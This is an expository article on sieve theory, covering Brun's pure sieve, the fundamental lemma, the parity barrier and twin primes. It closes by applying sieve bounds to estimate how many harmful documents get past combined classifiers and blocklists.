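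The lower bound of −17 is valid but useless, because the number of survivors cannot be negative. In this example, the bounds become informative at level 2 because few numbers up to 100 have three of these prime factors and none has four.

The website Theorem of the Day applies the same four primes to the integers up to 211, which include one multiple of all four, 210. The truncated sums are 211, −36, 65, 48 and 49. The level 2 sum is 16 too high, and 210 accounts for 3 of that excess. The level 3 sum is 1 too low, again because of 210. The product estimate is 48.2, slightly below the true count of 49, whereas for the integers up to 100 it was slightly above the true count. Without more information, one cannot tell whether the product estimate is too high or too low.

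With many primes, stopping early saves an enormous number of terms. For the integers up to a million and the 168 primes below 1,000, the sum up to level 6 has about 30 billion terms, while the full sum has 3.7 × 10⁵⁰. An integer up to a million can have at most seven different prime factors, because the product of the first seven primes is 510,510, and only eight integers in the range have that many. By the excess formula, each of those eight adds 1 to the upper bound at level 6, so the bound is 78,339, eight more than the true number of survivors.

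### Correct overlaps are enough

The proof uses no fact about primes or even about integers. It works for any finite collection of elements and any rules for catching them. In this general form the bounds are known as the Bonferroni inequalities, and *Notes on Inclusion-Exclusion and Indicator Functions* proves them for arbitrary finite sets. (The notes bound the number of elements caught instead of the number left, which reverses the directions, so that an odd level gives the upper bound.)

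The truncated sums do not require the rules to be independent. Suppose one rule strikes out the multiples of 2 and another strikes out the multiples of 4, so the second catches nothing that the first misses. Of the integers from 1 to 100, 50 survive, but multiplying the miss rates predicts 100 × ½ × ¾ = 37.5. The level 1 sum gives a lower bound of 100 − 50 − 25 = 25. The level 2 sum adds back the 25 integers that both rules strike out, which gives exactly 50.

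The method requires a correct count for every overlap it uses. *Revisiting the sieve of Eratosthenes* describes suitable problems as those where the goal is to count the elements with none of a set of properties, and where it is relatively easy to count the elements that have any chosen group of those properties. Divisibility fits well because counting the overlap for any group of primes takes one division.

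The sum is guaranteed to give a bound only if it uses the true overlaps, not predicted ones. For the integers up to 100, using x/d without rounding gives 22.4 at level 3, which should be a lower bound but is higher than the true count of 22. This happens even though each of the fourteen overlaps used was off by less than 1. A bound that uses predictions must therefore also allow for their errors, as Brun's estimate for primes does explicitly.

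### Predictions and remainders

Sieve theorists write the number of elements that every prime in a group catches as

|A_d| = g(d)·X + r_d.

Here A is the collection being sieved, X is the number of elements in it (or a convenient approximation), and A_d is the set of multiples of d in A. The function g gives the share of elements that each rule catches, so g(p) corresponds to a filter's catch rate. It is multiplicative, so the predicted share for a group of different primes is the product of their individual shares, as in g(6) = g(2)·g(3). The first term is therefore the overlap predicted by independence, and the remainder r_d is the true overlap minus that prediction. For the integers up to 100, g(d) = 1/d and X = 100, so the prediction for multiples of 6 is 16.67, the true number is 16, and r₆ is −0.67.

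If all the remainders were zero, the number of survivors would be X·V(z), where V(z) is the product of the factors 1 − g(p) over the primes up to z. The lecture notes *Brun's (Pure) Sieve* describe the aim of the method as justifying this approximation with a definite error. The simplest version, which goes by the name of Brun's pure sieve, bounds the error in terms of two quantities. Let Gₘ be the sum of g(d) over all products d of exactly m primes, and let Rₘ be the sum of the sizes of the remainders, ignoring their signs, over all products of at most m primes. Then, as Li (2024), in *Brun's Sieve*, derives,

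the number of survivors differs from X·V(z) by at most X·Gₘ + Rₘ.

This holds because truncation bounds both the true number of survivors and the product X·V(z). The true number lies between Tₘ₋₁ and Tₘ. The product is a complete inclusion–exclusion sum of predicted overlaps, so it lies between the two corresponding truncated sums of predictions. Those two sums differ by the last layer of predicted overlaps, X·Gₘ. Replacing predicted overlaps with true ones changes either sum by at most Rₘ.

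| Truncation level m | X·Gₘ | Rₘ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.6 | 0.6 | 118.2 |
| 2 | 48.1 | 3.7 | 51.8 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 13.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 6.8 |

*Guaranteed accuracy of the product estimate for the integers up to 100, sieved by 2, 3, 5 and 7. The actual error is 0.9.*

Raising the truncation level reduces the error from stopping early but increases the error from remainders. With four primes, there are so few remainders that it is best to keep every term. With thousands of primes, the remainders would overwhelm the estimate long before the end of the sum, so it is best to stop partway.

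Such a level exists because Gₘ falls very quickly. When G₁ᵐ is expanded, every product of m different primes appears m! times, once for each order of its factors. So Gₘ is at most G₁ᵐ/m!, and m! eventually outgrows G₁ᵐ. For the primes up to a million, G₁ is about 2.9, so Gₘ is at most 1.1% at level 10 and less than one billionth at level 20.

The remainders also add error. There are 78,498 primes up to a million and about 2.4 × 10⁴² ways to choose ten of them. Each remainder is smaller than 1, so R₁₀ can be at most slightly larger than that number. If x is 10⁴⁵, this is about 0.24% of the integers up to x. The product estimate for the share of integers with no prime factor up to a million is 4.1%, and the pure sieve guarantees this to within about 1.4 percentage points. Legendre's full sum, with 2 to the power of 78,498 terms, gives no useful guarantee.

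The guarantee depends on the remainders being much smaller than X. For whole numbers they are, because the number of multiples of d in any run of consecutive integers is within 1 of the run's length divided by d.

### Brun's theorem on twin primes

In 1912 the German mathematician Edmund Landau listed four problems about primes that he considered out of reach. One was whether there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Another was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. According to MacTutor's *Viggo Brun*, Brun's 1915 paper attacked both. Skau adds that experts expected Brun's approach to fail, and that Landau, at first a sceptic, later called him a pioneer.

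To count twin primes with a sieve, let the rule for each prime p catch a number n if p divides n or n + 2. The rule for 2 catches half of the integers. The rule for any larger prime p catches two out of every p, so g(p) = 2/p. By the Chinese remainder theorem, remainders on division by different primes occur in every combination, so g is multiplicative and the error r_d is at most 2ᵏ when d is a product of k primes.

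For n up to 100 and the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, the product estimate is 100 × ½ × ⅓ × ⅗ × ⁵⁄₇, or about 7.1. Six numbers actually survive (11, 17, 29, 41, 59 and 71), and each is the smaller member of a twin pair. The pairs that begin with 3 and 5 are missing because the sieve strikes out its own primes. In general, this removes at most z twin pairs, so the number of twin pairs is at most the number of survivors plus z.

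For large z, the product is close to a constant divided by (log z)², since each factor 1 − 2/p is close to (1 − 1/p)². The error must be small compared with x/(log z)² for the estimate to be useful. *Brun's (Pure) Sieve* sets the truncation level at ten times log log z, rounded down before multiplying. At that level, the error from stopping early is at most of the order of x/(log z)⁵. The remainders add up to no more than 2z^m, which stays below 2√x as long as

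z ≤ x^(1/(20 log log x)).

Both errors become negligible beside the main term as x grows. But the limit on z is so severe that for x = 10¹⁰⁰ it allows sieving only by the primes up to 8. The theorem describes what happens as x tends to infinity, and its constants were chosen to keep the proof short.

Taking z as large as the condition allows gives the result that the number of twin primes up to x is at most a constant times

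x·(log log x)²/(log x)².

The number of all primes up to x is about x/log x, so twin primes make up a smaller and smaller share of the primes. The bound also means that the nth twin prime must be fairly large, at least a constant times n·(log n/log log n)². The reciprocals of these numbers have a finite sum. It follows that

(1/3 + 1/5) + (1/5 + 1/7) + (1/11 + 1/13) + …

is finite, which Brun published in 1919. The sum of the reciprocals of all primes, by contrast, is infinite, as Leonhard Euler had shown in 1737.

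Brun needed only an upper bound on the number of twin primes to prove that the sum of their reciprocals is finite. His proof gave no value for the sum, now called Brun's constant, which is hard to pin down because the series converges slowly. Adding the reciprocals of known twin primes gives a lower bound, and a sieve has to limit the contribution of everything beyond the last computed pair. *Improved bounds on Brun's constant* (Platt and Trudgian, 2018) proves that the constant lies between 1.8405 and 2.2886. *Improved Upper Bound on Brun's Constant Under GRH* (Dunn, 2025) lowers the upper limit to 2.1594 by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which implies strong limits on how unevenly primes can fall among arithmetic progressions.

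Brun's theorem did not settle Landau's question, because the sum of reciprocals can be finite even if there are infinitely many twin primes. In a lecture printed in *Matematisk Tidsskrift* (1922), G. H. Hardy found much in Brun's work "very beautiful" but doubted that the methods of Merlin and Brun were strong enough to prove Goldbach's conjecture. According to Kontorovich, Atle Selberg later identified the obstacle, which is that sieves alone cannot distinguish numbers with an even number of prime factors from numbers with an odd number. A collection containing only numbers with an even number of prime factors can have almost the same overlaps as the integers but contain no primes. In the three-filter case, too, the same catches and pairwise overlaps allowed very different numbers of survivors.

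This obstacle, the parity barrier, still stood in October 2026, when *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026) described it as well beyond reach. Since Brun's time, mathematicians have proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. In September 2026, the OpenAI researcher Su Weijie reduced that distance to 186 with the help of GPT-6 Astra. But *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026) quotes him as saying that finer numerical work alone will not reduce it to 2.

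In 1920 Brun obtained a useful lower bound for a weaker problem, proving that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of two numbers with at most nine prime factors each. Farrugia traces the nine to the decision to sieve by fewer primes, which lets through numbers whose prime factors are all large. The pure sieve would not have been enough, because its limit on z lets through numbers with far more than nine prime factors. Brun had to sieve by much larger primes than the pure sieve allows, and he controlled the error by choosing which terms to drop based on the size of the primes as well as how many primes each term involved.

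## What does the fundamental lemma add, and what does it assume?

The fundamental lemma of sieve theory grew out of the more refined sieve that Brun used in 1920. It is a general theorem that gives conditions under which multiplying the miss rates predicts the number of survivors almost exactly. The lemma has many versions, and *An effective Bombieri-Vinogradov error term for sifting problems* (2025) uses the name for standard upper and lower sieve bounds in general.

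### One version in full

Ford (2023), in *Sieve Methods Lecture Notes, Spring 2023*, starts with a collection and one rule for each prime p up to z. The rules may catch elements for any reason, so the primes can be just labels, although the size of each label matters. As before, X is the approximate size of the collection, g(d)·X is the overlap expected among the rules for the primes dividing d if the rules were independent, r_d is the true overlap minus g(d)·X, and V(z) is the product of 1 − g(p) over all primes p up to z.

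Suppose that 0 ≤ g(p) < 1 for every p, and that for some constants κ and B

∏ (1 − g(p))⁻¹ ≤ (log w / log y)^κ · e^(B/log y)

whenever 2 ≤ y ≤ w ≤ z, where the product runs over the primes from y to w. Then, for every s ≥ 2,

survivors = X·V(z)·(1 + E) + Δ·Σ|r_d|.

The sum runs over all products d of distinct primes up to z with d ≤ z^s, and Δ is some number between −1 and 1. For s ≥ 100, the size of E is at most

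C·e^(−s log s + s log log log s + C·s).

The constant C depends only on upper limits for κ and B, so the same C works for every collection and every z. For s between 2 and 100, the lemma guarantees only that E stays below a constant, which also depends only on those limits.

For large s the term s log s outweighs the other two, so E shrinks faster than e^(−s), e^(−2s) or any other fixed exponential. Ford does not compute C, so we can't use this version to calculate a bound for a particular case. The lecture notes *Brun's combinatorial sieve* prove a version with explicit constants, though its bound shrinks more slowly. If K can replace e^(B/log y) in the condition above, E is at most K¹⁰·e^(9κ + 1 − s) when s ≥ 9κ + 1. For the integers and the rules "divisible by p", we can take κ = 1 and K = 2. The error is then at most about 4.6% at s = 20 and about two parts in a million at s = 30.

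### Predictions that multiply

Assuming that g is multiplicative does not by itself constrain the collection, even though it sounds like an assumption of independence. Anyone can choose a number g(p) for each rule, multiply these numbers to get g(d), and put whatever is left over into r_d. Ford notes that g(p) can be a convenient value close to the exact catch rate, such as 1/p for the multiples of p up to x. The only restriction is that g(p) must be below 1, since a rule that catches everything leaves nothing to estimate.

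The main term can be computed because g is multiplicative. If we split the primes up to z into blocks by size and keep only the products d with a limited number of primes from each block, the sum of ±g(d) over these products factors into smaller sums, one for each block. Each smaller sum is close to that block's factor of V(z) if the limit is high enough. This part of the proof uses only g, not the actual collection.

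### The sieve dimension

The displayed condition limits how much the rules in any range can shrink the collection. Its left side is the factor by which the rules between y and w would reduce the number of survivors if they were independent. For the primes between √z and z, log w / log y is 2, so the predicted reduction is at most a factor of about 2^κ. The factor e^(B/log y) allows for irregularities among the small primes.

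The smallest κ that works is the sieve dimension, and g(p) is roughly κ/p on average. The sieve of Eratosthenes has dimension 1, and the twin-prime sieve, whose rules catch two out of every p integers, has dimension 2. In *Lectures on sieves*, Heath-Brown finds sums of two squares by sieving only by primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. These are about half of all primes, so the dimension is ½.

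In the proof, the dimension controls how many rules catch a typical element at once. It implies that the catch rates g(p) in the block from √z to z add up to at most κ·log 2 plus a small correction, however large z is. As in the pure sieve, if the catch rates in a block add up to L, the predicted overlaps of order k add up to at most Lᵏ/k!. When L is around 1, this bound quickly becomes tiny as k grows. If L were 50, the predicted overlaps might keep growing until order 50, and stopping early would be useless.

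The condition bounds g only from above, so a sieve of low dimension also satisfies it with a higher κ. *Horizontal estimates for Kloosterman sums under Hecke eigenvalue constraints* (November 2026) uses this in a proof to apply one set of coefficients, built for dimension 4, to two problems, one of dimension 2 and one of dimension 4.

In higher dimensions, the remainders must be small over a larger range of d before a sieve can guarantee any survivors. In dimension 1, that range must extend to slightly more than z². With the best methods in Ford's 2023 table, it must extend to about z^4.27 in dimension 2 and z^6.64 in dimension 3.

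### Remainders that are small in total

The third assumption is that the sum of |r_d| for d up to z^s is small compared with X·V(z). The lemma holds without it, but then the remainder term may be larger than the estimate. Applying the lemma depends on the facts mainly through this assumption, because the remainders measure how far the real overlaps differ from a product.

The proof uses the sum as the pure sieve does, to bound the error from replacing true overlaps with predictions. Here the sum covers the products d up to z^s instead of those with at most m primes.

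The lemma requires a bound only on the total error across the overlaps. For instance, one can approach twin primes by sieving the numbers p + 2 for all primes p up to x. The overlap for d is then the number of these primes for which d divides p + 2. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem of 1965 bounds the sum of the resulting errors for d up to nearly √x, without showing that any particular error is small. Ford uses this bound to derive that p + 2 has at most six prime factors for infinitely many primes p.

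Choosing s involves the same compromise as choosing the truncation level, since a larger s makes E smaller but adds more remainders. For the integers up to x, each remainder is below 1, so their total is at most z^s, and z can be almost as large as x^(1/s). If z grows more slowly than every fixed power of x, s can tend to infinity and the product becomes exact in the limit. At z = √x, s must stay below 2, so the lemma is consistent with the product's 12% overestimate of the primes.

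### Choosing terms by size

Plain truncation keeps every product of at most m primes, and m has to grow with z. A better choice of coefficients cannot remove this requirement. Brady (2021), in *A Semidefinite Framework for the Sieve*, considers every valid upper bound that uses only products of at most 2m primes, whatever its coefficients. If the sum of the catch rates diverges, as it does for 1/p, and m stays fixed while the number of primes grows, the ratio of each such bound's main term to V(z) grows without limit. Good coefficients must therefore depend on the sizes of the primes as well as their number.

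We can see which terms we may drop by sorting the caught elements by the smallest prime whose rule catches them. The number of survivors is |A| minus the sum, over all the primes p, of the number of elements that the rule for p catches and no smaller prime's rule does. Each number in that sum is the number of elements of A_p that survive sieving by the primes below p, so we can expand it in the same way and repeat this for the new counts. This gives a tree of products p₁p₂p₃…, with the primes in decreasing order and the signs alternating with depth.

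A whole branch at an odd depth subtracts a count of elements, so deleting it never lowers the total. Deleting any set of branches at odd depths therefore gives an upper bound, and deleting any set at even depths gives a lower bound. *On the least prime ideal and Siegel zeros* (2015) notes that these inequalities hold for any choice of cutoffs. Plain truncation is the special case that deletes everything below a single depth.

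The beta sieve, which Rosser and Iwaniec found independently, picks the branches by size. For an upper bound, it keeps a branch at odd depth m only if

p₁·p₂·…·pₘ₋₁·pₘ^(1 + β) < y,

where y is the largest d allowed and β is a fixed number above 1. The lower bound applies the same test at even depths. The power of pₘ reserves room for further primes, so a branch made of large primes ends early and a branch made of small primes can continue for much longer.

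In the earlier example with the integers up to 100 and the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, let y = 100 and β = 1.1. Each prime on its own passes the test, and the upper bound does not test pairs. Among the triples, 30 and 42 pass (for 42, the test value 7 × 3 × 2^2.1 is about 90), but 70 fails, because 7 × 5 × 2^2.1 is about 150, and 105 fails too. The bound is 100 − 117 + 45 − 3 − 2 = 23, which exceeds the true number, 22, only because it miscounts 70. Plain truncation at level 2 gave 28.

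Small primes hardly increase d, so this gain has little drawback. Ford proves his results with a simpler relative of the beta sieve, due to Christopher Hooley, in which the saving is easy to calculate. For a general upper bound, he divides the primes into those from z^(1/4) to z, those from z^(1/16) to z^(1/4), those from z^(1/64) to z^(1/16), and so on. He allows at most 0, 2, 4, 8, … primes from the successive blocks. d is therefore at most z^(2/4 + 4/16 + 8/64 + …), which never exceeds z, even though d may have many prime factors. The dimension condition gives every block about the same total catch rate, so these growing limits soon leave out almost nothing. Ignoring the top block weakens the bound by only a constant factor. To prove the fundamental lemma, where losing a constant factor would be too much, Ford allows slightly fewer than s primes from the top block and two more from each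 block below it.

For twin primes, the plain cut gives an upper bound that exceeds the conjectured order of magnitude by a factor of (log log x)². Choosing terms by size removes this factor. It also lets Ford sieve by primes up to x^(1/8) and still prove that many numbers survive, so there are infinitely many n such that n and n + 2 each have at most seven prime factors.

At least with the explicit constants above, the fundamental lemma improves on plain truncation only when z is astronomically large. Suppose x = 10¹⁰⁰ and we sieve by the primes up to z = 10,000. With s = 20, the explicit lemma guarantees the product estimate to within 5%, while plain truncation at level 20 guarantees it to better than one part in a billion. The lemma needs such a large z because the truncation level has to rise only in proportion to log log z, which is about 2.2 here, while s stays fixed.

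### What the lemma still needs to know about overlaps

The rules' joint behaviour still matters under the fundamental lemma, even though the main term is a product of miss rates. The lemma requires approximate low-order overlaps instead of exact high-order ones, and these low-order overlaps must be close to a product.

The earlier rules for multiples of 2 and of 4 show what happens when the remainder is large. Their catch rates are exactly right, but they overlap on 25 numbers instead of the predicted 12.5, which leaves a remainder of 12.5. The product therefore predicts 37.5 survivors instead of the true 50. The lemma still holds because its remainder term covers the difference, but the estimate is 37.5 plus or minus at least 12.5.

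What counts as "low-order" also depends on the size of the primes. A product d ≤ z^s can contain at most 2s primes above √z, but it may contain many more small ones. We therefore need to know only how groups of up to about 2s rules overlap among the largest primes, but we may need much larger groups among the smallest. For integers, these overlaps are easy to calculate, because one division gives the size of any overlap to within 1. Ford observes that the sieve problem would be trivial if the rules were exactly independent. The lemma extends that case to rules that are nearly independent in all groups up to the chosen level.

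### The parity problem

A sieve may not be enough to determine whether anything survives, even when the remainders are small over almost the widest range anyone could hope for. Atle Selberg proved this with two sets of integers. One contains the integers up to x with an even number of prime factors, and the other contains those with an odd number. Prime factors are counted with repetition, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three.

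By the prime number theorem, each set contains about half of the integers up to x. A multiple of d has the form d·m, and multiplying by d either preserves the parity of the number of prime factors for every m or reverses it for every m. If d is not too close to x, the values of m up to x/d are almost evenly divided between the two parities, so each set has about x/(2d) multiples of d. So X = x/2 and g(d) = 1/d describe both sets, and in both the remainders have a small total for d up to nearly x.

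Sieving both sets by the primes up to √x leaves only 1 and the primes above √x. Since 1 has no prime factors, it belongs to the even set, and every prime belongs to the odd set. When x is a million, one element of the even set and 78,330 elements of the odd set survive.

The two sets' overlaps differ, and the full inclusion–exclusion sum would give the right answer for each set if every overlap were known exactly. But a sieve that uses only X, g and limits on the remainders must produce bounds that hold for both sets, so its lower bound can be no higher than about 1 and its upper bound no lower than about x/log x.

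No choice of coefficients can get around this. Heath-Brown explains why by treating the search for the best sieve coefficients as a linear programme, which means minimising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Every such problem has a second problem, its dual, with the same best value. Here the dual is essentially to find a collection that fits the given information and has as many survivors as possible. Selberg's odd set is a solution for the upper bound, and his even set is one for the lower bound.

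Heath-Brown also derives how many elements of each set survive for smaller z, and the results show how the parity problem fits with the fundamental lemma.

| Largest prime z | Even set | Odd set |
|---|---|---|
| x^(1/2) | 0 | 1.78 |
| x^(1/3) | 0.82 | 1.19 |
| x^(1/4) | 0.98 | 1.02 |

*Survivors in Selberg's two sets as a multiple of the product estimate X·V(z), in the limit of large x.*

At z = x^(1/4), the two sets' survivor counts differ by only about 4%, and the gap keeps shrinking rapidly as z falls. The fundamental lemma applies where the counts are nearly equal. In dimension 1, the figures in the table are also the best upper and lower bounds that any sieve can guarantee from this information.

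There are about x/log x primes up to x, and because of this limit, the best upper bound from a sieve of this kind is about twice that. According to *Sieving intervals and Siegel zeros* (2020), Selberg found his examples while trying to reduce this factor of two. He noticed that the main contribution to his sieve sum came entirely from integers with an odd number of large prime factors.

Getting past this limit requires a different kind of information. In *Asymptotic sieve for primes*, Friedlander and Iwaniec add a bilinear condition, which concerns products m·n and allows separate weights on m and n. Selberg's sets fail this condition. If we give m and n each the weight +1 when it has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number, the combined weight is +1 for every product in the even set and −1 for every product in the odd set, so the bias hidden in individual overlaps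 becomes as large as possible. Friedlander and Iwaniec used bilinear information to prove that infinitely many primes have the form a² + b⁴.

A small amount of bilinear information may not be enough to guarantee primes. Ford and Maynard (2024), in *On the theory of prime-producing sieves*, show that for any level of ordinary overlap information short of x itself, a collection can satisfy every condition and still contain no primes if the range of bilinear information is below some minimum. *Variants of the Selberg sieve, and bounded intervals containing many primes* (2014) gives an informal argument that parity prevents sieve methods from showing that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 6 apart, even under strong conjectures of the ordinary kind about how evenly primes are distributed.

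## What happens when Brun's method is applied to document filters?

Sieve bounds apply to document filters without a new proof. *Extensions of the Furstenberg-Sárközy theorem via the arithmetic level-d inequality* (Adajar, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) states the fundamental lemma with an arbitrary set of integers for each prime. If we number the harmful documents from 1 to H and label each filter with a prime, the numbers of the documents that a filter catches form such a set, so the lemma applies.

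In this version of the lemma, each element has a non-negative weight. A developer could weight documents by their length in tokens, and the lemma would then estimate how much harmful text survives instead of how many harmful documents do.

| Sieve theory | Document filters |
|---|---|
| An integer in the collection | A harmful document |
| X, the size of the collection | H, the number of harmful documents |
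| A prime p | A filter |
| The multiples of d | The harmful documents that every filter in some group catches |
| g(p) | The filter's catch rate |
| 1 − g(p) | The filter's miss rate |
| g is multiplicative | The predicted overlaps assume independence |
| r_d | The remainder: the true overlap minus the predicted one |
| X·V(z) | The survivors predicted by multiplying the miss rates |

*Terms of sieve theory and their counterparts under any-flag removal.*

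Document filters have no natural counterpart to the size of a prime. The fundamental lemma uses that size to decide which overlaps to keep, so a developer would have to assign a prime to each filter, perhaps giving larger primes to filters that catch less. Plain truncation doesn't use the size of the primes, so it doesn't require this choice.

### A few strong filters

Most primes divide very few integers. Half of all integers are divisible by 2, but only about 1% are divisible by 101. A good classifier, by contrast, catches most harmful documents, so truncation works badly on it.

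Suppose five independent filters each catch 90% of harmful documents. Their miss rates can then be multiplied, so one harmful document in 100,000 survives. The truncated sums, as shares of the harmful documents, are as follows.

| Truncation level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated sum | 1 | −3.5 | 4.6 | −2.69 | 0.59 | 0.00001 |

*Truncated inclusion–exclusion for five independent filters with a catch rate of 90%.*

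The even levels give upper bounds on the share of harmful documents that survive. The bound is 460% at level 2 and 59% at level 4, both weaker than the 10% bound that any one filter guarantees on its own. The sum becomes useful only at level 5, which requires the developer to know how many harmful documents are caught by all five filters.

The error arises because a document that t filters catch adds an excess of C(t − 1, m) to the bound at level m. Here, on average, 4.5 of the five filters catch each harmful document, and 59% of harmful documents are caught by all five. Each of these adds 6 to the bound at level 2 and 1 at level 4, so most of the error comes from the documents that are easiest to catch.

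As with the primes, the predicted overlaps become small only at orders well above the sum of the catch rates. Stopping early therefore helps only if there are many more rules than that sum, which is 4.5 for the five filters. Ford's general form of the pure sieve sets the truncation level at four times the logarithm of 1/V(z), which would be 46 here.

Brun's method still gives a weak bound when the filters' errors are correlated. In the three-filter case, the level 2 bound is 790 survivors out of 1,000, or 79%. But a survivor must get past both filters in every pair, so it follows directly from the same pairwise figures that at most 3% survive.

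Truncation works better for escalation, where the survivors are the documents that at least one stage misses. We can then apply inclusion–exclusion to misses instead of catches, and misses are rare for good filters. With the same three filters as stages, the miss rates add up to 30%, which is an upper bound on the share of documents that survive. Subtracting the 3% joint miss rate for each of the three pairs gives a lower bound of 21%. The true share is 21% plus the joint miss rate of all three filters, which is at most 3%, so the true share is at most 24%.

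### Remainders that grow with the corpus

Under any-flag removal, the fundamental lemma may not improve on plain truncation, because its error includes the remainders. Its main term is the product of the miss rates, which is small for strong filters.

For two filters, the remainder is H times the covariance of their misses. In the three-filter case with 1,000 harmful documents, each pair catches 830 documents in common, but would catch 810 if their misses were independent. The remainder is therefore 20 for each pair and 60 for all three pairs, or 6% of the harmful documents, while the main term is one document, or 0.1%.

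If we label the filters 2, 3 and 5, the pairs correspond to d = 6, 10 and 15. These are all below 5², so at s = 2 the lemma's error includes all three remainders. The lemma then gives a survivor share of 0.1% with a margin of error of at least 6 percentage points, which is weaker than the 3% bound from any one pair. A larger s widens the margin by adding the remainder for the overlap of all three filters. Independence predicts 729 documents in that overlap, but the true number is between 760 and 790, which adds another 3.1 to 6.1 percentage points.

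A larger corpus does not help, because the remainder for each pair of filters stays at 2% of the harmful documents. It is 2,000 with 100,000 harmful documents and 200,000 with ten million.

In the application to integers by Adajar and colleagues, by contrast, the rule for each prime catches the integers that leave certain remainders when divided by that prime or a power of it. As in the twin-prime sieve, the error in each predicted overlap therefore has a limit that depends only on the rules, however long the interval of integers is.

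*Sieve in expansion* (2010) describes sieve rules as behaving "up to a point" as if they were independent. For a fixed set of primes, the product estimate becomes exact as the collection grows. The estimate doesn't improve this way for a fixed set of document filters, because its error comes from documents that are hard for several filters at once, and these make up the same share of a larger corpus of the same kind.

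Some sieve theorems explicitly exclude this situation. One in *Brun's (Pure) Sieve* requires every remainder to be at most d·g(d), a limit that does not depend on the size of the collection. For two filters labelled 2 and 3, each with a catch rate of 90%, the limit is about five documents. Larger labels would raise the limit, but they would also increase the theorem's error term, which is a power of the largest label.

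If the filters erred independently on each document, chance would still produce remainders, but they would grow only with the square root of H. Two filters that each miss 10% would typically have a remainder of about 28 among 100,000 harmful documents and about 285 among ten million. For three such filters, the main term would grow from 100 documents to 10,000 over the same range, so the estimate would become proportionally more accurate as the corpus grew.

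Even a very small correlation between the filters' errors is enough to spoil the estimate from Brun's method. With three filters that each miss 10% of harmful documents, the error correlation would have to be below about 0.0004 for the pair remainders to total no more than a tenth of the main term. In the three-filter case it is 0.22, and researchers have measured similar or higher values between language models.

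Filters that fail on the same documents also let more documents survive than the product suggests, which is the opposite of what happens with large primes. Large primes overlap less than independence predicts, so fewer integers survive than the product suggests when we sieve up to √x.

### A blocklist as a sieve

Brun's method is better suited to a system with thousands of weak rules. O'Brien and colleagues built a blocklist of 6,178 terms. We can treat each term as a filter that catches the documents containing it, and count a document's hits as the number of different listed terms it contains.

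Suppose first that one hit is enough to remove a document, that harmful documents average two hits, and that the terms appear independently. If all the terms are equally common, each catches only about 0.03% of the harmful documents. The catch rates of the thousands of terms then add up to 2, which resembles the situation with primes.

If Sₖ is now the sum of the overlaps of order k as a share of H, then S₁ = 2 and Sₖ is almost exactly 2ᵏ/k!. The upper bounds at levels 2, 4, 6 and 8 are 1, 0.33, 0.156 and 0.137, and the true share of survivors is 0.135. The bound at level 8 is about 1% too high, even though the full sum has 6,178 levels.

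Lu's *Topic Course on Probabilistic Methods (Week 10) Poisson Paradigm* presents Brun's sieve as a general theorem about such counts. If Sₖ tends to μᵏ/k! for every fixed k, the number of hits tends to a Poisson distribution with mean μ. This is the usual distribution for a count of many rare, independent events, and it gives a share e^(−μ) of documents with no hits. The proof truncates the sum at a level where 1 − μ + μ²/2 − … is close to e^(−μ), so it uses only the overlaps up to that level.

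That theorem describes a limit, while a real list is finite. The lecture note *Stein Chen Method for Poisson Approximation* proves an explicit error bound. Let pᵢ be the share of documents that contain term i. The probability that the number of hits falls in any chosen set differs from the Poisson value by at most

((1 − e^(−μ))/μ)·(S + Δ).

Δ is the sum, over all ordered pairs of dependent terms, of the share of documents that contain both terms. S is the sum of pᵢ·pⱼ over the same pairs plus the sum of pᵢ² over all terms. If all 6,178 terms are independent, Δ is zero and the bound is about 0.03 percentage points.

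Dependence between terms quickly loosens this bound. Suppose the list consists of 3,089 pairs of two-word phrases, and a phrase counts as a hit if both its words appear anywhere in the document. The two phrases in each pair share a rare word. Their other words each appear in a tenth of the harmful documents, and all the words occur independently. A document that contains one phrase then has a one-in-ten chance of containing the other phrase in its pair. With an average of two hits, Δ is 0.2, and the Stein–Chen bound on the error is 8.7 percentage points.

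The Janson inequality, which Lu also proves, gives much tighter bounds here. It applies when each rule catches documents that contain every item in some set and the items appear independently. The product of the miss rates is then a lower bound on the share of documents that survive, and e^(−μ + Δ/2) is an upper bound. For the phrase list, these bounds are 13.5% and 15.0%, and the true share is 14.9%. Terms that share words in this way can only increase the number of survivors under a one-hit rule, but a small Δ limits the increase.

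A list of exact file fingerprints is even simpler. Each fingerprint matches only copies of one file, so no document matches two fingerprints and all the overlaps are zero. If S₁ is again a number of documents, the number of survivors is exactly H − S₁.

A developer with a representative sample of known harmful documents does not need truncated sums to estimate what share a blocklist would miss. One pass over the sample is enough to count the hits in each document and find the share with none. The sums could be useful if the developer knew only how often terms and small groups of terms occur, for example from published statistics about documents it cannot access. The theory also implies that, when choosing terms, it matters how often they appear together as well as how often each appears.

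### Requiring two hits

The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues flags a document only if it contains at least two listed terms. We could treat each of the 19 million possible pairs of terms as a separate filter, but there is a more direct method. Cheng, in *A Unified Approach to Jordan's Formula, Inclusion-exclusion Principle and Bonferroni Inequalities*, starts from Jordan's formula of 1867, which gives the share of elements with exactly r hits:

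Sᵣ − C(r + 1, r)·Sᵣ₊₁ + C(r + 2, r)·Sᵣ₊₂ − …

The corresponding formula for at least r hits replaces each C(k, r) with C(k − 1, r − 1). With r = 2, the coefficients are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the share of harmful documents that survive a two-hit rule is

1 − S₂ + 2S₃ − 3S₄ + 4S₅ − ….

A document with one hit contains no pairs, so it counts as 1 and survives. One with three hits contains three pairs and one triple, so it counts as 1 − 3 + 2 = 0. One with four hits counts as 1 − 6 + 8 − 3 = 0. The answer depends on how often terms occur together. The average number of hits does not by itself affect it, because S₁ does not appear in the formula.

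Truncating this sum also gives bounds, but now the odd levels give the upper bounds. Cheng proves that a truncated sum is exact only if no document has more hits than the truncation level.

| Truncation level | One-hit rule | Two-hit rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 (upper) | −1.000 (lower) |
| 3 | −0.333 (lower) | 1.667 (upper) |
| 4 | 0.333 (upper) | −0.333 (lower) |
| 5 | 0.067 (lower) | 0.733 (upper) |
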